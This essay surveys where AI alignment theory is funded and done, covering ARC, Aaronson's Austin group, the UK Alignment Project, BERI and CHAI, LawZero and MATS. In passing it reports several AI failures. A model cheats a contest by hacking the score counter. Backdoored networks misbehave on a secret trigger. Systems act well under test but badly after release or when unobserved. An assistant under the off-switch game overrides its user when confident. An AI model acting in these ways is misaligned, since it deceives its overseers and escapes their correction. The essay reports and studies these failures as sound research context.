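ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* dates Christiano's contributions to before April 2024, when he was still at ARC. The change of goal in 2025 therefore came while he was away, which suggests that the programme doesn't depend entirely on its founder. When Christiano came back in 2026, Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano also works one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

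In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's work the most promising single backup. That work depends on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a computer could learn the explanation while it trains the network. He gives the second claim less than an even chance.

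He thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To count as a success, ARC would have to explain trained networks automatically, extend the method to real-world data and answer questions that researchers cannot answer by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

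These are personal guesses by someone recruiting for the project. Christiano mentions one of the main arguments against joining, which is that existing methods may well be able to work, in which case the greater danger is that companies apply them badly. More people working on those methods might then do more good. But the estimates at least let a donor see how large a gamble ARC is. A public grant panel that prefers safe projects, as the NIH's seem to, would probably hesitate over a plan whose own director gives it one chance in ten.

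Christiano's expectation that failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months is unusual for theoretical work. His one fairly clear criterion is that ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. However, ARC will judge for itself whether it has failed, and the many possible variations on a method could make it tempting to continue.

The measurable target also matters to his plan to automate ARC's research. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the automation lead would make this more systematic. ARC describes the contest partly as an experiment in automated research, since a language model can keep changing an algorithm as long as its score improves. But a model can also improve the score by cheating, and ARC warns contestants that its software for counting their operations is easy to hack.

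Work that can't be scored will be harder to automate. Christiano expects that AI systems may keep producing conceptual work that looks good but isn't, even as they speed up other research. ARC would then still need people who can judge whether a new definition is good.

### What a department could do

A computer science or mathematics department could do much of the work on estimators. ARC has already solved related problems in pure mathematics, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. A theorem about an estimator includes its error and computing time, so referees could compare it with earlier results. Random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, are a harder open problem, and ARC thinks solving it could lead to major progress on its general conjecture. ARC already has some academic ties, including work with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's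 group.

The AlgZoo models would also suit a department. They are public, cost almost nothing to run and have a clear test of success. They are risky for a doctoral student, because ARC has worked on the 432-parameter network without matching sampling, and a partial explanation might not be enough for a thesis. A supervisor could reduce the risk by starting the student on the smaller networks or asking for a proof about a simpler task.

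Turning a trained network's structure into a usable explanation would be harder to work on in a university. ARC admits that its ideas here are half-baked and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". An assistant professor would have little to show a tenure committee after several years on this question. A tenured professor could take that risk, but might not have colleagues nearby who knew the subject. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people work on the agenda.

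Philosophers could help with another neglected part of the plan. Even with a perfect estimator of a model's behaviour, someone would still have to decide which behaviour to reward, and ARC has spent very little time on this question recently. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI system that makes the world better from one that only persuades its user that the world is better. According to ARC, few people know enough about both its methods and alignment in general to work on the problem productively. A department could teach this background once ARC had written it down.

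ARC's full plan would eventually require cooperation from the companies that train the most advanced models, because ARC wants to build the explanation of a network during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from the finished code, and a trained network might be just as hard to explain. ARC says it is likely to collaborate with such companies in the long term, and a university group would have to do the same.

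## Philanthropic and public grants to departments

A university department could take on a good part of ARC's programme, but it would need funding for the students and postdocs who would do the work. Two funders have recently paid for alignment research at universities. Open Philanthropy gave one professor the money to build a group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held an open competition.

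### A theory group at Austin

Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, best known for his work on quantum computing. In 2022 he took leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. In 2025 he received what he calls a large grant from Open Philanthropy to build a group in theoretical computer science "motivated by AI alignment". Aaronson reports in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that two doctoral students and several undergraduates had already started.

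The group studies three topics from his time at OpenAI. The first is interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network. The second is cryptographic backdoors, hidden changes that make a network misbehave when an input contains a secret signal. Finding a well-made backdoor may be as hard as breaking a code. The third is how a trained system generalises to situations unlike its training data.

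Standard learning theory has little to offer on the third topic. Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits 1,150 random examples. The chance that a particular rule with an error rate above 1 per cent fits all of them is less than:

**0.99¹¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 100,000**

There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is below 1 per cent. The learner can be 99 per cent confident that its rule will be right at least 99 per cent of the time, but only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. The rule could fail every time in a situation the examples never covered, without contradicting the theorem. An AI system that behaves well in testing and badly after release has failed in this way. Aaronson thinks theorists can usefully extend the theory to cover such failures.

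Aaronson also wants the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone working on alignment can bring a problem in theoretical computer science. Some of his students already work closely with ARC, whose founder, Christiano, was once his student. Taking outside problems could limit disciplinary drift, because people who care about alignment would choose some of the questions. However, a student who answers one of these questions well may have contributed only a small part of another researcher's paper.

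The announcement describes plans but includes no theorems. The comments on *OpenAI!*, Aaronson's 2022 post about his leave, give a better idea of what such a group might try to prove. One project he was considering was a theory of learning in environments where a wrong move "might kill you". A commenter called Vanessa, almost certainly Kosoy, replied with a result about an agent that has a list of possible environments, with a probability for each and a table showing what each action does there.

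If the agent can recover from any mistake, a fast method called Thompson sampling works well in the long run. The agent picks an environment at random according to the probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the real one, updates the probabilities and repeats. If some mistakes are permanent, a single wrong guess may be fatal, so the agent has to plan its experiments in advance. According to the commenter, finding even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also quickly solve many famous problems that have no known fast solution.

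The commenter had also considered giving the agent one safe way to behave and letting it discover other safe actions from there. Such an agent would never take a long-term risk, even a worthwhile one.

### Why Aaronson waited

Aaronson had known about the people worried about AI risk since around 2005, but he kept his distance from the subject until he could point to systems like GPT-3 to justify it to critics. He could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades while mainstream scientists opposed them. He argued that the best time to start working on a fringe topic is when one can see how it will become mainstream, but admitted that this reasoning might be self-serving.

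Universities more or less left agent foundations to MIRI in 2013, as they would have if every professor had followed this rule. Aaronson's is only one account, but it suggests that disciplinary norms can influence even well-established professors with secure jobs.

Money was not the main obstacle for him either. When readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he said he needed a technical question that interested him and that he might be able to answer. He described his record of working on topics out of duty as "absolutely terrible". A grant can help such a professor expand a project, but someone has to interest him in the problem first. Jan Leike of OpenAI did this by writing to him after seeing his reply.

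### The worry that theory is shaped to look important

Commenting on the 2025 announcement, Mostafa Touny worried that theoretical computer scientists were competing with the success of practitioners and shaping their research so that it "LOOKS important". He linked to an essay by Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, that he said warned the field about this. Touny also asked why proofs should do more for AI safety than engineers' work.

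Aaronson replied that theorists had been central to earlier progress in computing, notably by creating the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether they could help with alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer and that his main alternatives were moral philosophy and political advocacy.

Aaronson had given a fuller defence to another commenter, who doubted that anyone could have a theory of alignment without a theory of deep learning. He expected theory to play a smaller role than experiment, but he recalled an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made to him when he joined OpenAI. They argued that seeing a system work is enough for most purposes but not for safety, so people have a reason to care about what they can prove, even if that is much less than what is probably true.

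This is a good reason to want proofs, but it only partly answers Touny. A theorem can be correct and still concern a model so simple that we learn little from it about real systems, and a researcher who needs funding has a reason to exaggerate the connection. The comparison with cryptography is limited in a similar way, because cryptographers found definitions of security that engineers could use, while alignment theorists are still looking for equivalent definitions. Aaronson's point about his own skills explains why he should work on theory if he works on alignment at all, but a funder could hire engineers instead.

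Aaronson's work at OpenAI is some evidence that he can produce useful ideas. He designed a way to watermark AI-generated text so that people could identify it. OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared losing customers, but Aaronson says that Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per funded project.

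The Alignment Project's total, worth about $34 million, is large for this field. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The competition was open to universities, nonprofits and companies. The table shows six of the winning projects. It assigns each project to the organization where its leaders work, and classifies it as theory if its main task is to define, model or prove something.

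| Leaders | Where they work | Subject | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale and MIT | Incentives and information for controlling AI | Theory |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse School of Economics and Northwestern | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Theory |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of misalignment | Theory |
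| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | More predictable training | Theory and large experiments |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | Whether models can tell they are being tested | Experiments |
| LawZero | Nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system designed to be safe | System building |

University professors lead all three theory projects among these six, and the only nonprofit is building a system. But the six can't be treated as representative of all 60, because the AI Security Institute picked three of them to illustrate its range and the others come from announcements by Stanford MS&E, TSE and the ELLIS Institute (2026). Universities are more likely than small nonprofits to have press offices that publicise their grants.

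Even a full count would involve some judgement, because some grant recipients are affiliated with both a nonprofit and a university. For example, Amii (2026), a nonprofit AI institute in Alberta, announced grants for two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who are also professors at the University of Alberta.

The Yale and MIT project shows that a department can add economic expertise that few people at an alignment nonprofit would have. Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how to design rules and control information so that self-interested people behave in a desired way. One of their topics is memory. The designer of an AI system can make it forget, which people can't do to each other. For example, a tester could offer the system the same bribe a thousand times, and it would treat each offer as the first.

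The programme's advisers also seem sympathetic to theory. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven, five of whom are professors. Two of the professors, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, argue for provable guarantees. Another adviser is Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant, an overlap that shows how small the field is. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it does not say that its advisers took part.

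### How a grant steers research

A tenured professor can keep her job without publishing much more, but the students and postdocs she hires with a grant need papers to build careers. A postdoc with two years of funding has to start applying for jobs after about a year, and the hiring committees will consist of learning theorists or economists. A funder that never asks for papers may therefore still increase the pressure to publish.

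A theorist who uses a grant to build a group becomes more like the laboratory heads in the study by Tripodi and colleagues, who kept up their output after tenure. She will probably produce more papers, but she may hesitate to give a student a question that could take five years and produce no result. She could work on such questions herself, if managing the group leaves her time.

The department's standards also affect who joins. Doctoral applicants to Aaronson's group go through the university's ordinary computer science admissions, and postdoc applicants send representative publications and two letters of recommendation. These requirements help keep quality high, but a self-taught researcher like Kosoy might have struggled to get in when she started.

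Funders influence research directly by choosing which topics to support. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* describes $14.5 million of grants from April 2022, many of them to university professors. As the title implies, the grants were for work with deep learning systems, so a professor who wanted to study idealised reasoners would have needed other funding.

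The Alignment Project was broader, but its list of suggested questions leaned towards ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the list mostly reflected what the institute's own teams and collaborators had worked on, and that other ideas were welcome. Applicants who needed money may still have thought it safer to choose a question from the list.

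The selection process probably favoured projects with a clear plan. The institute judged each first application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and made more than nine in ten of its rejections at that stage. A long shot like ARC's programme might score well on innovation but badly on feasibility.

Shortlisted applicants then got more help than most grant agencies offer. Each spent four weeks working with a "research sponsor" from the institute to improve the proposal, including its argument for how the work would make AI safer. Winners can also discuss their ideas with one of the institute's alignment researchers throughout the project. This is sensible, since an economist or physicist new to alignment may have nobody in her department who would notice if the work drifted away from it.

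The payment terms are less suitable for theory. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute pays monthly in arrears after receiving reports on agreed milestones, and gives advances only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait for the money, but an organisation as small as Kosoy's CORAL might not be able to. Because nobody can predict when a proof will be finished, milestones give theorists a reason to promise results they already more or less know how to get. Manso's finding that short contracts make it harder to encourage exploration also applies here, although a two-year grant is less restrictive than its monthly payments suggest.

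Silverstein and Ganguli's project shows how drift might happen under such a grant. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. The project will first test whether this method works at a meaningful scale, and then whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. The first test would interest machine learning researchers even if it didn't help with safety. If the group published only that part, the grant would have paid for a better training method without establishing whether the method helps with alignment.

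Funding particular projects, as the forum commenter Steven preferred, reduces but does not remove the risk that professors will relabel their existing work as alignment research. Applying an existing tool to a new problem is often good science, and a funder may not be able to tell this from relabelling until the results come in.

The fund's backers also include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence the selection of projects and only increases the number the fund can support. The dates give this some support, since the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and the ELLIS Institute announced its grant nine days before OpenAI announced its contribution. But a professor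 who hopes for another grant might hesitate to criticise a company that helps to pay for it.

### How long the money lasts

In February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The institute's page on *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, the institute said on the website for *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A professor who had planned to hire a student with second-round money would have had to change her plans within months.

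American public funding has also become less reliable. When Aaronson announced his grant in 2025, he cited a report in *Science* that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded. He had applied for several grants to continue his quantum research and feared that the outcome would depend on whether the NSF survived as "more than a shadow of what it was".

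A student who loses a fellowship also loses some independence. An NSF fellowship belongs to the student, who can choose a supervisor and a topic. A student without one usually has to work on something a professor already has money for. While alignment theory has generous donors, cuts like these could therefore bring more people into it, including some who would rather study something else. Those people would have a strong reason to describe their old interests as alignment research.

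Philanthropists don't depend on a legislature's budget, but there are few of them, and much of their money comes from the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on two companies' stock market listings. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi expects new donors to appear when people can sell their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If investors lost confidence in AI, several donors might have to cut their grants at once.

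Lightcone Commons, a shared platform for donors that opened in 2026, may at least make researchers less dependent on any one funder's opinion. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Each donor chooses which evaluators to follow, so a project can get funding if one evaluator rates it highly, even if the others don't.

Professors can protect themselves by keeping more than one line of research, as Aaronson has done with quantum computing. This is harder for a postdoc hired only to work on alignment.

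## Nonprofits beside university groups, and professors who left

Donors can also help a university group by funding a separate nonprofit to work alongside it. This is one kind of hybrid arrangement, a formal tie in which a university and a nonprofit share people, money, services or a research programme. Aaronson's students in Austin and ARC mostly share research problems. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, gives more practical help by hiring people and buying equipment for university researchers. Its first major partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Other academics have gone further and moved to a nonprofit or founded one.

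### Assistance games

Stuart Russell directs CHAI, part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) states that donors support the centre with gifts and that it aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

AI researchers usually give a system a fixed objective and study how well it pursues that objective. CHAI studies assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to learn them while it acts. CHAI (2020) calls this model strictly more general than the usual one, which is the case where the machine already knows the preferences.

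The off-switch game, which Russell and three colleagues published in 2017, is a small example. Suppose an AI assistant is considering a plan that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −8. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her switch it off if she objects.

| What the assistant does | Value if the plan is good (60%) | Value if the plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
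|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the user decide | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

The user knows what she wants, so she stops the plan only if it is bad. The assistant therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, even though it has no separate goal of obedience. If it were certain of her preferences, it would gain nothing by asking her.

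The argument is weaker if the user makes mistakes. In this example, the assistant should let her decide only if she chooses wrongly less than about 35 per cent of the time. If it were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, it would ignore her if her error rate were just over 4 per cent. It would also need to know how often she makes mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't learn this from behaviour alone. Thornley's proposal doesn't rely on the assistant's uncertainty, but it requires an AI system with unusual preferences.

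This kind of theory suits a computer science department because a referee can check the calculation, and a doctoral student can change one assumption, such as the user's error rate, and prove a new result. The risk of disciplinary drift is that students will keep varying the game because each variation can be published, whether or not they learn anything about real systems from it.

### Why a university group needs a charity

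Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, took leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI and BERI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. One of BERI's first donors gave it $14,838 in March 2017. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) explains that a nonprofit independent of any university could help several groups and act faster than a university.

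BERI (2017) described an early example in a grant proposal. CHAI was arranging its first conference at short notice and outside business hours, and Berkeley's staff were not available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI has since offered researchers many other things that are hard to get through a university. It lists equipment, software, food, an Uber account and expert help among the common ones, and does not charge for its services.

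Open Philanthropy had the impression that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It made at least five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI, totaling about $3 million.

| Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI, and BERI's own core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
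| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers for one year and support for CHAI for two |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, computing time and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

Much of this money paid for things theorists seldom need. Open Philanthropy funded the engineers because professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help, and it says the largest grant was for computing. The interns and administrative help are more relevant to theory.

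In October 2017, the same funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended gifts of $1,450,016 directly to Berkeley for a four-year project on AI safety. Two professors, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, would each spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. A donor who wants to pay for professors' time and doctoral students usually has to go through the university, since it employs the professors and awards the degrees, but a charity can pay contractors and interns itself.

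### How an internship works

The internships are a good example of how BERI and CHAI divide the work:

1. The donor gives the money to BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* sets out the $500,000 grant and what it covers.
2. Applicants apply to CHAI, which publishes a list of mentors. CHAI named seven on one such list and let applicants say whom they would most like to work with.
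3. A mentor from CHAI's list supervises the research.
4. BERI uses the grant to pay the intern's stipend and any software or computing costs.

*CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an online listing with an AI-generated summary, advertises typical terms of 12 to 16 weeks of research at $5,000 a month in person or $3,500 a month remotely. According to the listing, most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. At the in-person rate, $500,000 would pay for 27 to 36 interns if none of it were spent on software or computing.

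BERI can also hire staff for a professor. In 2026, it advertised for a part-time assistant to Jaime Fernández Fisac, who runs a robotics laboratory at Princeton. The assistant would support the laboratory's research operations, publications and outreach for 10 hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The job would last six months at first, for total wages of $9,100 to $13,000. Fisac would get help without asking Princeton to create a post, but BERI expected to extend the job only if fundraising went well.

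The arrangement's main saving is probably time, and it is harder to say how much money it saves. When a donor pays BERI, the university takes no overheads, but donors still have to cover the cost of BERI's own staff, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017. Open Philanthropy justified its first grant by the difficulty of spending university money flexibly, and did not argue that BERI would be cheaper.

### Whether the help makes a difference

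In January 2022, BERI surveyed people at the 14 university groups it worked with. On average, respondents thought that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54 per cent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own effort. Only one respondent said that BERI had made any projects slower or more difficult.

These figures probably overstate how much BERI helped. It sent the survey to 58 people, mostly those it had helped recently, and 28 replied. They were judging a free service that many of them presumably wanted to keep. BERI also didn't ask whether the extra projects were any good. Still, professors can plausibly tell when someone has saved them a month of paperwork.

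At the start of 2024, BERI served 37 university groups with two full-time core staff, up from one a year earlier. By April 2026 it had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, and its 2025 grants exceeded $8.26 million. It was then looking for a deputy director who would eventually take over and whose job would be "five or six roles at a larger organization".

So a professor who uses BERI to avoid her university's bureaucracy depends on a very small team instead. BERI has also relied heavily on one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his contributions at more than $7 million by July 2022, over twice Open Philanthropy's. If BERI closed, CHAI's professors would keep their jobs and doctoral students but would have to find another way to pay for contractors and interns.

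### From Melbourne to Timaeus

Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, whose *Dr Daniel Murfet* lists his papers on algebra and geometry in journals such as *Advances in Mathematics*. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes that he had most recently worked on statistical learning theory, and that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. He does not give his reasons there, so his move is not evidence that Melbourne's publication demands or teaching load drove him out.

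Murfet's earlier training is relevant to AI because Timaeus makes heavy use of singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to systems such as neural networks. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, so that only the product *ab* affects the output. If the right output is always zero, every pair of weights with *ab* = 0 is a perfect solution, and on a graph these pairs form two lines that cross at the origin.

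Ordinary statistical theory assumes a single best pair of weights, with a smooth bowl of worse solutions around it. The theory fails when a whole set of solutions is equally good, particularly where the lines cross. Algebraic geometers have tools for describing such points, and singular learning theory uses them to work out which solutions a learner will favour as it sees more data. In this example, the two weights together count for about as much as one weight would in the ordinary theory.

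A mathematics department was a good place to learn those tools, and at Timaeus he can direct a team that applies them to alignment full time. But when a mathematician leaves, the department usually loses a teacher and a potential supervisor, and it may replace him with someone in a different field, which would make students there less likely to encounter his subject.

Resigning is also harder to reverse than the leave Aaronson and Vivalt took. Someone who resigns has to compete for a new post, and a hiring committee may give little credit for work published outside mathematics journals.

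### Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 and kept his chair at the Université de Montréal. The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025) reported that he would lead more than 15 researchers. LawZero's first project is Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world rather than act in it, and to oversee AI agents that do act.

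The UK AI Security Institute, which is funding a version of LawZero's design, describes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to behave as little like an agent as possible. LawZero therefore needs people to build and train models as well as theorists, so it is only a partial guide to where purely theoretical research should be based.

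Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero*, citing Bloomberg, puts LawZero's starting funds at $30 million. That is not far below what the Alignment Project had for 60 projects. At its launch, LawZero named donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who also fund BERI. Bengio is the most cited computer scientist in the world, so few other professors could raise as much.

Bengio made time for this work by stepping down as scientific director of Mila, a nonprofit AI institute that he founded in Montreal. Mila said that the change would let him spend more time on AI safety research and international governance. He kept his professorship and a research chair funded by a Canadian programme, and continued to supervise dozens of master's and doctoral students. Mila appointed an interim director and later announced Hugo Larochelle, a long-standing collaborator of Bengio's, as the permanent one.

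Mila also hosted LawZero during its incubation, and LawZero called Mila its "operating partner" in a press release. A new nonprofit that can use an established institute's administration has less to build, but it has to stay on good terms with that institute.

This arrangement keeps more of the university's advantages than Murfet's move did. Bengio's students can still earn degrees from a recognised university, while LawZero can hire full-time researchers for a project he chose. The weak point is his time, and a doctoral student could reasonably worry about how much attention she would get. Bengio describes himself as a full professor, LawZero's co-president and scientific director, and Mila's scientific adviser.

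She might also find it hard to refuse a question that would help LawZero, because the supervisor suggesting it would also be the head of LawZero. In a department, a student can at least appeal to other professors, who have no stake in the nonprofit.

### Where shared control causes trouble

Two organisations that share a researcher can disagree about who owns the results. If BERI pays an intern, a Berkeley mentor suggests the problem and the intern writes the code, all three might have some claim to the work. Theorists usually care more about credit and freedom to publish than about owning a proof, so an agreement on authorship may settle most cases. Secrecy would be harder to resolve. A nonprofit with a nondisclosure policy like MIRI's could not easily give a doctoral student a sensitive question, because universities normally expect to make a thesis public.

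Shared staff may also have two managers. The assistant in Fisac's laboratory would presumably take daily instructions from Princeton but depend on BERI for the contract. If the fundraising failed, Fisac's approval of the work would not be enough to keep the assistant employed.

BERI helps groups and academics at universities, so a theorist who leaves to work independently may lose its administrative help when she most needs it, even if the partnership was successful. In the nonprofit's survey, one researcher complained that after leaving a university group they had lost BERI's support and had to move operations to another organisation.

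The university can also refuse to cooperate, as Oxford did when it froze hiring at FHI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that GPI could still hire because a nonprofit, the Forethought Foundation, helped it get around the philosophy faculty. The commenter added that FHI had been trying to do the same. A former FHI employee, jtm, replied that most or all of GPI's staff were university employees, as far as jtm knew.

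If jtm is right, GPI had not found a way to avoid the faculty. A charity like BERI could have paid contractors to help FHI during the freeze, but it could not have given them posts at Oxford.

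## Doctorates and the programmes that stand in for them

Someone who wants to become an alignment theorist can spend five or six years on a doctorate or about ten weeks at a nonprofit, and some people do both. BERI, for example, can pay a student's wages for a summer but cannot award a degree.

### What a doctoral student gets

An American doctoral student usually takes courses for a year or two, then works under an adviser until she has enough original results for a thesis. Mike Winer, who now works at ARC, lists a physics doctorate at the University of Maryland from 2019 to 2024 in his *Curriculum Vitae*. Doctoral pay is low. According to Transformer, the average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. In return, the student gets years of supervision and a degree that qualifies her for academic posts in her field, which is useful if alignment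 funding runs out or she loses interest in the subject.

The main difficulty is finding an adviser, because few professors work on alignment theory. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson invited applicants to the doctoral programme at Austin to name the subject on their forms, but most departments have no such adviser. Professors sometimes follow their students' interests. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia is "not hurting for students" who want to study AI safety. She and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing researchers towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings. Theorists may respond more slowly, as Aaronson did when he held back until somebody brought him a technical question he liked.

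### Ten weeks at a nonprofit

MATS, the programme through which Kosoy mentored newcomers, has grown quickly. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a first full-scale cohort of 31 fellows and 7 mentors, while its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

The autumn 2026 MATS programme, which runs for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December, has a separate track for theory. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. CHAI advertises the same monthly rate for in-person interns. Some MATS fellows can get an extension, which in the summer programme lasted six months or more. The extension matters for theorists because MATS expects many of them to keep refining their results after the ten weeks.

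Fellows get a fair amount of attention from their mentors. One mentor on the theory track, almost certainly Abram Demski, studies when one learning system can justifiably trust another. By default he offers each fellow an hour alone and a two-hour group meeting every week, or 30 hours in all. He wants people with both philosophical and mathematical skill, because a fellow with only the mathematics may struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Fellows at ARC work in its Berkeley office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three. A doctoral student who met her adviser for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, would have had 200 hours after five years, as well as time to fail at something and start again.

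It is hard to say how well MATS works for theorists. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS reported that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A later MATS page gives 75 per cent for people who took part before 2026. These figures combine theorists with experimenters and policy researchers. They also have no comparison group, and people who get into a selective programme might well have found jobs in the field without it.

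ARC offers visiting posts directly, typically for ten weeks and at any time of year. ARC says that most of its team joined this way. The posts are partly a long job interview. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), ARC expected to invite around half of its visitors to stay, and its *Researcher (expression of interest)* now gives the figure as a third to a half. Most salaries are between $150,000 and $400,000. A visitor who doesn't get an offer leaves with some experience but no qualification. ARC also hosts shorter stays. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit at Winer's invitation.

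Other programmes assume that applicants already have most of their training. For its 2026 residency, PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, wants people with doctoral, postdoctoral or equivalent research experience in subjects such as mathematics and theoretical physics. The residency's topics include embedded agency and decision theory, both long-standing interests of MIRI's. A programme like this can help a mathematician move into alignment research, but it doesn't replace the doctorate.

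Small groups can be harder for strangers to enter than doctoral programmes. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer it is "so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet everyone else. Doctoral admissions also favour applicants whose referees the committee has heard of, but a department has staff and an annual routine for assessing people it has never met.

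### Where researchers trained

ARC listed five full-time researchers in September 2026. The table covers these five, three other people described as ARC researchers by themselves or in biographies, one former MIRI researcher, and Kosoy. It draws on CVs, personal websites and mentor biographies on MATS pages such as *Victor Lecomte* and *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The last column is based on Christiano's thesis, Neyman's own summary, and the stated research fields of the others who trained before joining.

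| Researcher | Organisation | Doctorate | Thesis on alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ARC | Berkeley, learning theory | Not directly |
| Jacob Hilton | ARC | Leeds, set theory (MATS) | No |
| Victor Lecomte | ARC | Stanford, theoretical computer science (MATS) | Probably not |
| Mike Winer | ARC | Maryland, physics (Winer) | Probably not |
| Wilson Wu | ARC | None mentioned (MATS) | – |
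| Eric Neyman | ARC, not on the 2026 list | Columbia, theoretical computer science (Neyman) | One chapter |
| George Robinson | ARC, not on the 2026 list | Studied number theory at Oxford, completion not stated (MATS) | Probably not |
| Alek Westover | ARC, not on the 2026 list | None, recent MIT graduate (Westover) | – |
| Evan Hubinger | Formerly MIRI | None, bachelor's degree from Harvey Mudd College (Longterm Wiki) | – |
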